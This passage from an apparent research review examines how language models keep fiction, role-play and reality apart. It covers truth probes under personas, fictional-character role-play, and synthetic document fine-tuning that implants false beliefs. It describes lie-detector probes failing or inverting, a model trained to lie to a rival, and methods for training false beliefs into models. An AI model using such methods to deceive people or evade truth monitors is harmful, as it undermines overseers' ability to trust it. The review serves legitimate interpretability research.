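At layer 30, the gap was positive because the average score of the believed claims fell less than that of the rejected claims (0.91 versus 1.88), so a positive gap doesn't mean that the believed claims started to look true. The scores of simple facts that hold in every era fell even more, by 2.38. Playing Darwin gives a model no reason to doubt such facts, so the prompt must cause much of the drop by shifting all the scores. The study therefore relies on contrasts between groups.

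Some of the gap may come simply from having any context at all. In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the persona's description with questions and answers about the person's life, which produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30. Encyclopedia facts unrelated to the person still produced a gap of +0.33.

Another result is relevant to whether a story displaces real facts. Prompting did not significantly lower the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected, relative to truths the era accepted. The model could favour Darwin's mistaken beliefs over other falsehoods without lowering the scores of the facts that contradict them. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the two groups of truths covered different topics.

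Second, a separate probe distinguished believed from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, using a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). If models treat stories the same way, they could represent "true in this world" without changing what they represent as true of reality. But the believed falsehoods were abandoned theories, while the rejected ones were claims that people already knew to be false, so the probe may have detected some other difference.

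An appendix lists ten fictional characters as controls, including Gandalf, Sherlock Holmes and C-3PO. Their prompts include source text and replace the historical beliefs with claims that are true in the characters' universes, such as "The Force binds the galaxy together". This could have been the study's most direct test of fiction, but the paper gives no separate results for these characters and only pools them with the other personas to check whether further training changes the probe's direction. The conclusion that role-play is shallow therefore rests on historical personas.

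### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The margin compares a true answer with a false one, so a negative value means that falsehoods look truer than facts. The gap compares two groups of falsehoods, so it could be large even if both groups look false, and it can't show by itself whether falsehoods look truer than facts. But Sturgeon and colleagues also checked the scores and found that those of the believed claims stayed close to those of the rejected ones, so the different measures don't fully explain the disagreement.

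Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message, while the answers in the Gemma experiments were in the model's own reply. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, object that putting a statement in the user's message doesn't show whether the model would make the claim itself. The difference in placement probably explains little of the disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant change when they moved the statements into the model's turn, and Gemma's probe also inverted after conversations that Gemma hadn't written.

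The choice of token may matter more. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B one-line prompts such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican" and measured how closely it associated concepts such as "liberal" and "good". These associations differed between political personas about twice as much at the last token before the model's reply as when averaged over the text. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of a statement, while Lampinen and colleagues read the answer itself, where the role the model is playing may have more influence.

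Giving a model a persona can change a truth probe's results without a long conversation. Kozlowski and colleagues also applied probes trained without a persona to disputed claims about subjects such as elections and climate change. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one. The probes mostly remained accurate on ordinary facts, so whether a claim is disputed seems to matter. A probe's results should therefore be harder to change for the location of the Eiffel Tower, which nobody seriously disputes, than for the disputed question of whether language models have experiences.

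von Klinski and colleagues provide the closest comparison because one of their three models was also Gemma 3 27B. They prompted the models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and scored true and false answers under the same prompt. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Several existing probes did worse than that, but a new one never fell below 0.9 in any of the models. Its training included questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer, which is much the same precaution as training on opposite day.

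That precaution didn't prevent the inversion after the long conversations. Both experiments used Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The conversations are the most likely cause, although the topics and tokens also differed.

### Playing a role and telling a story

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, rather than changing what it believes. As evidence, they replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The margin also partly recovered when they extended the chakras conversation so that the user asks the model to review its claims and the model criticises them. This would explain why a science-fiction story has less effect, since the model tells it without taking on a role.

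But Darwin is also a role, and playing him changed little. The important difference may be whether the pretence is explicit. A prompt that tells the model to be Darwin makes the pretence clear, as does a request for a story. It is less obvious in a conversation where a model gradually comes to claim that it is conscious.

The test questions may also have a different meaning after a story. After the conversation about consciousness, "Do you experience qualia?" is addressed to the character who has been speaking. After a story about some other model, it is addressed to the assistant, and a model that keeps the story separate should answer as it did before. A small shift is therefore the right result, but it doesn't show whether the model registers the events as true *within* the story. Testing that would require questions that begin with "In the story".

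The form of the text could also matter. The conversations consist of questions and replies, like the test, whereas a story is one long reply. After a conversation, a model may simply continue the pattern of its earlier answers. To rule this out, a researcher would need to put the same claims, equally often, into both a story and a conversation.

Two stories can't support a general rule about fiction, however many questions the researchers ask about each. If half of all stories inverted the probe, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither of two randomly chosen stories did. Ruling out an inversion rate of one in ten with 95% confidence would take 29 stories with no inversions. Both stories were also science fiction written by the same model.

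Other evidence suggests that a model can use a false claim without registering it as true. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen3-8B model and used a refined version of the logit lens to translate its middle-layer activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were much more prominent than without the false fact, even while the model processed text that treated the fact as true, written by a version trained to believe such facts. But these were bare assertions, which a model may flag as mistakes. A novelist who moves the Eiffel Tower hasn't made a mistake, so a story might not produce the same signal.

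### A truth test for the tower

For the tower story, the statements should specify which world they are about. If the story stops before the night of the move, a researcher can score four of them, placing the tower in Rome or Paris, either "in the story" or "in reality". This gives two margins:

*M*_story = φ(story, Rome) − φ(story, Paris)

*M*_real = φ(reality, Paris) − φ(reality, Rome)

| Outcome | *M*_story | *M*_real |
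|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Positive | Positive, about as large as without the story |
| Competition, with Rome stronger | Positive | Negative |
| Competition, with Paris stronger | Negative | Positive |
| Overwriting | Positive | Negative |

If the words "in the story" and "in reality" had no effect on the scores, the two margins would be equal and opposite. Competition could also make both margins positive, just as it could produce right answers to all four questions. Under competition, repeating "Rome" in the story should shrink *M*_real, whereas under separate storage *M*_real should stay the same.

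The signs are the same whether Rome has overwritten Paris or the two compete and Rome is stronger, so a negative *M*_real wouldn't show that Paris had disappeared. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on exchanges with the ally had an average AUROC of 0.006 on exchanges with the rival, an almost perfect inversion. With the ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. A probe trained on both kinds of exchange scored 1.000 on the same activations.

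The model therefore still held the truth, although it may simply have kept a copy from the prompt. Paris was not given in the prompt, so the model would have to retrieve it from its weights. To test for overwriting, a researcher should train a truth probe on many stories that contradict reality, with labels based on the real facts, and then apply it to new landmarks and new stories. If the story had overwritten the fact, this probe would fail too, at every layer.

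A positive *M*_real also wouldn't show that the model still represented Paris at the positions of the story's own words. The test statement names the tower again, as a question about reality does, and the model could recall Paris from that new mention.

The evidence suggests that *M*_real would stay positive after a short story that is clearly fiction, because the tower's location is undisputed and the two science-fiction stories had little effect. A role might be harder for the model to keep separate from reality. Researchers could compare three versions of the same facts, in which the user tells the story, the model tells it on request, or the model plays a guide who shows visitors around the tower in Rome. If role-play lowers *M*_real, the drop should be largest in the third version, and *M*_real should recover when the user asks the model to step out of character. If the drop comes from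 repetition instead, a story that mentions Rome as often as the guide does should lower *M*_real just as much.

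## Fictional universes learned in training

In the tower example, a model can distinguish the story from reality partly by where the information comes from, since Rome comes from the prompt and Paris from the weights. In the invented example of competition, that cue was enough to answer all four questions correctly. Hogwarts and Eton College both come from the weights, so a model that calls one school fictional and the other real must have learned the difference in training.

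Labeling each name as real or fictional would not be enough either, because Harry Potter catches his train at King's Cross, a real London station, from a platform that doesn't exist.

### Asking whether Harry Potter is real

To find out whether a model marks such things as fiction, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, ask it "Is Harry Potter real or fictional?", begin its reply with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the two endings. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of an ending *c* and |*c*| is its length in tokens, including the full stop, they first compute

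*P̃*(*c*) = *P*(*c*)^(1/|*c*|),

so that longer endings aren't at a disadvantage. The score for an entity *e* is then

*p*(*e*) = *P̃*(real) / (*P̃*(real) + *P̃*(fictional)).

Each score is an average over seven wordings of the question and several system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. *Separation* is the average score of real entities minus the average score of fictional ones.

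The entities are people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. Fifty are real, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, and 49 come from published fiction, such as Frodo Baggins and the Death Star. The other 47 are names that Nutter and colleagues made up and couldn't find on the web, such as Orrenhaus Labs. On a sample of 120 entities, the open model Qwen3-14B gave the real ones an average score of 0.91, the ones from published fiction 0.07 and the made-up ones 0.06.

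These scores understate the model's confidence. Suppose the endings "real" and "fictional" are each two tokens long and have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0004. Their square roots are 0.2 and 0.02, which gives a score of 0.91, although "real" is a hundred times as probable. The remaining 96% of the probability goes to other continuations. This is realistic, since for four of the seven wordings the two endings together typically had less than 5%. Nutter and colleagues therefore also had the model write its own replies, which another model judged. Excluding unclear replies, Qwen3-14B described 99.7% of the real entities as real, but only 0.9% of the known fictional ones and 1.4% of the made-up ones.

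The test was built to measure how later training changes a model, so Nutter and colleagues kept only questions and entities on which the unmodified models did well. The high scores before that training are therefore partly a result of selection. Only five of 156 entities failed, all with Llama-3.3-70B, but eight of the fifteen wordings did, and three of those hardly separated real from fictional. One was "In truth, Frodo Baggins is", with the endings "real" and "not real". A sentence like that normally continues with a description, so the result may be weak evidence of what the model knows. Still, the models separate real from fictional most clearly when the question offers the two as a choice.

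The known fictional entities are the more informative group. A model could classify Orrenhaus Labs as fictional simply because the name is unfamiliar. Frodo is familiar, so a model that relied only on familiarity would classify him as real.

The distinction is less sharp in the activations. Nutter and colleagues trained truth probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements that the entities exist. On the unmodified models, the probes separated real entities from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 (guessing gives 0.5), well below what the written replies would suggest. This may be partly because truth probes also respond to what is true within a well-known fiction, as Ying and colleagues found.

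### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

Marking Frodo as fictional would be of little use if reading about him disrupted the model's knowledge of real people. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested a similar effect in 21 open models. It placed 100 statements in the prompt, then asked whether a real fact, such as that the city of Surat is in India, was true, false or neither. Some lists contained statements from known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names that no model could have seen before, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

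If *B*₀ is the set of real facts that a model accepts without a list and *B* the set it accepts with one, the retraction rate is

ρ = |*B*₀ \ *B*| / |*B*₀|,

the share of accepted facts that it gives up. The table shows the median across models.

| Statements in the prompt | Locations of cities | Definitions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Known fiction, true and false within it | 27% | 34% |
| Known fiction, only what is true within it | 17% | 29% |
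| Invented names spelled like real words | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

Invented names did more damage than familiar fiction, even when the spelling was similar, though the difference was less clear in a third field, medical treatments. Training that links Bikini Bottom to a cartoon gives a model a basis for not applying it to Surat, which it lacks for Norminsk. But answering "neither" counted as giving up a fact. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model may pick "neither" because it seems to suit the exercise, even if what it learned about India is unchanged, so I wouldn't read the 17% as the share of facts that fiction had displaced.

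 The rates are best used to compare one kind of list with another.

In the first two rows, lists that were accurate about their fictional worlds disturbed the models less than lists that also contained errors about them. We would expect this if the models register whether a statement is right within its own universe. The facts the models lost were often ones they had learned only weakly, such as the meanings of rare words, so a well-known fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower is probably less likely to be lost.

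The study also tested probes without changing the prompt. The researchers relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained a probe on the new labels and measured the share of real facts that it now rejected. The rate stayed below 2% for cities and below 8% for words. This measures how easily a linear boundary can be redrawn, not whether the model changed what it treats as true. A probe can learn many different groupings because it has thousands of dimensions to work with.

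### Answers from inside a universe

A harder case is a model that plays a character who lives in the fictional world. Five of the 15 characters in von Klinski and colleagues' role-play experiment live in such worlds: a wizard from Harry Potter's Britain, a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, a patriot from Black Panther's Wakanda, a Party member from *1984*, and a Nazi governor of New York in a world where the Axis won the war. Each got about 100 questions whose answers differ between the character's world and ours. The model answered every question both as an ordinary assistant and in character, and the experiment then tested whether a probe ranked the true answer above the false one.

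A probe can succeed just by recognising the prompt if each answer stays under the prompt that produced it, so von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers under the character's prompt. One existing method uses the model's activations at its reply to the question "Did you lie?" On Llama 3.3 70B, this method's AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.328 when the two answers shared a prompt, meaning that it mostly ranked them the wrong way round.

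They tested three things that a probe might be detecting instead of truth:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable, as they did in 83% of the original pairs. In the test, a game awards points for wrong answers until the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt says that someone called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her.
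- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The probes did worst on the compliance test. With Llama, all but one of the older probes scored below chance on it, and the exception had ranked every pair wrongly in the test about Nora. When a model plays a wizard, a probe of this kind may therefore detect only that the model is following instructions. The new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained got perfect scores on all three tests with Llama.

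Even this probe scored lower on fiction. On Llama, with each answer under its own prompt, it scored 0.914 for the wizard, 0.919 for the Federation citizen, and at least 0.973 for every other character. The next table gives its scores when both answers shared the character's prompt.

| Character | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard (Harry Potter) | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.979 |
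| Federation citizen (Star Trek) | 0.894 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Party member (*1984*) | 0.988 | 0.858 | 0.972 |
| Wakandan patriot (Black Panther) | 0.985 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Nazi governor | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.999 |
| Average of all 15 characters | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about these worlds become entangled with facts about reality because the worlds are consistent and the training data describes them at length. Consistent with this, a fictional character had the lowest score in all three models and with either arrangement of prompts. But the explanation poorly predicts which fictional characters score low. On Gemma 4, with each answer under its own prompt, the wizard scored 0.998, the second-best result of all 15. The Wakandan never fell below 0.96 on any model. A Nazi New York mixes false facts with real places more thoroughly than Hogwarts does,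 yet the governor scored 0.99 or more on two of the three models.

Chance probably doesn't explain the Llama result, because a score near 0.91 on about 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.02. Likelihood doesn't explain it either, because the flat-earther scored 0.992 even though his false answers were closer in probability to the true ones than the wizard's were.

The questions may be part of the problem. One of the wizard's questions is "Is a winged horse a living animal?" The answer "yes" is false in our world and true in his, and it is unclear which world the question is about. Asking a Ptolemaic astronomer whether the Earth goes round the Sun doesn't create this ambiguity, because he lives on the same Earth we do. A probe that partly tracks truth within fiction would therefore make errors on the wizard even if the model kept his world perfectly separate from ours. Adding "in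 the real world" to the questions would test this.

The prompts also describe the characters differently. Most of the characters are "staunch", "dogmatic" or something similar, which suggests that their beliefs are one-sided. Only the wizard and the Federation citizen are "lifelong" members of their worlds, and those two did worst on Llama. On Gemma 4, however, the "orthodox" Party member did about as badly as the Federation citizen when each answer had its own prompt, so the wording can't fully explain the differences.

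The wizard's scores were all above chance, so the model's activations still contained some information about which answer was true in reality. This is evidence against overwriting, but it doesn't show that the model would have recalled the real fact unaided, because the researchers supplied the true answer and the probe only had to detect the model's response to it.

### Writing a world into the weights

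Researchers can't rerun the training of a large model without Harry Potter, but they can teach a model about a new world and study the effect. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a language model first writes several paragraphs about a world in which some false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. It then generates tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that fit this world. The researchers then train a second model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

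These documents present the false world as fact, unlike novels, which are also discussed on the web in reviews and interviews that treat their stories as invented. The method therefore shows how a model learns a false world that nobody has labelled as fiction.

Slocum and colleagues measure how deeply the model believes the new claim in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. *Robustness* is whether the model maintains the claim when warned that it has been taught something false, when asked to find errors in a text, or when debating another model for four turns. The third measure is whether the model's activations represent the claim the same way they represent true statements.

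The researchers compared training a model on false claims with putting the claims in a system prompt. For the prompt, they chose the most effective of 20 model-written versions designed to be as convincing as possible. Both methods made Llama 3.3 70B apply the false claims in related tasks. Under pressure, the prompted model often abandoned the claims, while the trained model mostly kept them. Editing the weights directly, the general approach used to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, did poorly at getting the model to apply a claim in related tasks.

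How well a false claim took hold depended heavily on how much it contradicted what the model already knew. Plausible falsehoods about recent events took hold well, but a claim such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law remained fragile. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would surely be fragile too.

An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly scored the false claims as true and the real facts as false, after both prompting and training. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell true from false, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

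One of the features the stricter probe relied on responds to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some falsehoods it learned in training a little like suppositions, even though the documents present them as fact. Slocum and colleagues also found more words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected this difference instead.

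### What a model learns from invented events, and how long it lasts

The form of a text affects what a model learns from it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events with their own people and places. GPT-4o wrote a structured list of facts about each event, then documents in five styles, including news reports and blog posts. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

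The models memorised the fact lists almost word for word but learned least from them. Varied documents worked better. There were far fewer lists than documents, so the models also saw each list more often, and this repetition may have encouraged memorising over learning. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents were important for getting a claim to spread.

Accuracy also rose on questions about events left out of training, almost as much as on events the model had read about. The invented events may overlap more than intended, or the model may have learned what sort of answer such stories tend to have. In an established universe such as Star Trek, a model that has read enough of the stories could also guess correctly about an episode it has never encountered, so a right answer doesn't show that it stored that particular fact.

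How long a model remembers a made-up fact depends on whether it conflicts with common knowledge. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted texts from a collection called Outlandish into training and then continued training on other material. Facts that conflicted with common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of training steps. Facts that fitted common knowledge and randomly scrambled text faded much faster. This is consistent with the fragility of the gravity claim, because a model can remember an outrageous statement for a long time and still drop it when challenged.

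*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), which used 1,320 texts from the Outlandish dataset, found that the contradicting facts also affected what the model made up in response to logically unrelated prompts. The probability that the model gave to a text's key words before learning it predicted the size of this effect. Two changes to the procedure, one to the texts and one to the weight updates, reduced the effect by 50% to 95% without preventing the model from learning the new fact.

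### When the line between fiction and reality moves

Training a model on documents about a false world can also change how it classifies fiction that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger gave a version of the real-or-fictional test to 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on documents about a different false fact. They matched every fictional entity with a real one of the same kind, such as Hogwarts with Eton and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. Separation between real and fictional entities fell from 0.938 to 0.620 for invented entities, but only from 0.992 to 0.925 for known fiction. The real entities kept their high scores, so separation fell because the models accepted things that don't exist as real.

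Nutter and colleagues found a much larger effect in Qwen3-14B. They trained it on documents describing the behaviour of PRISM-4, an AI system from an invented company. After training, the probability the model assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. The table compares the average scores in both studies and includes the share of written replies for the second model.

| Model and measure | Known fiction taken as real | Invented names taken as real |
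|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, endings compared | 0.2% → 6% | 0.8% → 34% |
| Qwen3-14B, endings compared | 7% → 53% | 6% → 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, written replies | 1% → 30% | 1% → 58% |

Known fiction also holds up better than invented names in the written replies, which brings the two studies' results closer together. The training documents probably explain much of the remaining difference. Training on text that treats PRISM-4 as real teaches the model to accept names it has never seen, whereas many of Sutradhar and Roger's false facts concern real things, such as Apple's founding. When Nutter and colleagues trained five false claims into Qwen3-14B instead, its separation of real from made-up entities fell by 20 points rather than 56.

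None of the PRISM-4 documents concern Harry Potter, so the training can't have taught the model anything new about him. It seems to have shifted how readily the model calls things real. Two further results support this. When Nutter and colleagues trained the pre-chat version of the model on the same documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model, Harry Potter's score rose only to 25%. Putting a special tag in front of every document also halved the average score for known fiction, from 52% to 26%, presumably because the model associated the false world with the tag. A marker also helped Yamin and colleagues' small models learn when a supposition applied.

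In the probes of the model's activations, however, the gap between real and made-up entities narrowed mainly because real entities looked less real. Made-up ones looked only slightly more real. The completion test showed the opposite, so it remains unclear what the training changed inside the model.

When a false fact is only in the prompt, the untrained Qwen3-8B's activations mark it as false. The words for "false" and "wrong" that Sutradhar and Roger found there already appear right after the fact, before any question or answer. The ten strongest words in each middle layer included an average of 0.534 of these words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. In copies trained on a false fact, the average was 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts that other copies had learned. The average for those other facts was still lower than in the untrained model, which suggests that the training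 had weakened the signal in general.

A model can retain the original fact even when the signal is missing. Slocum and colleagues' model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.
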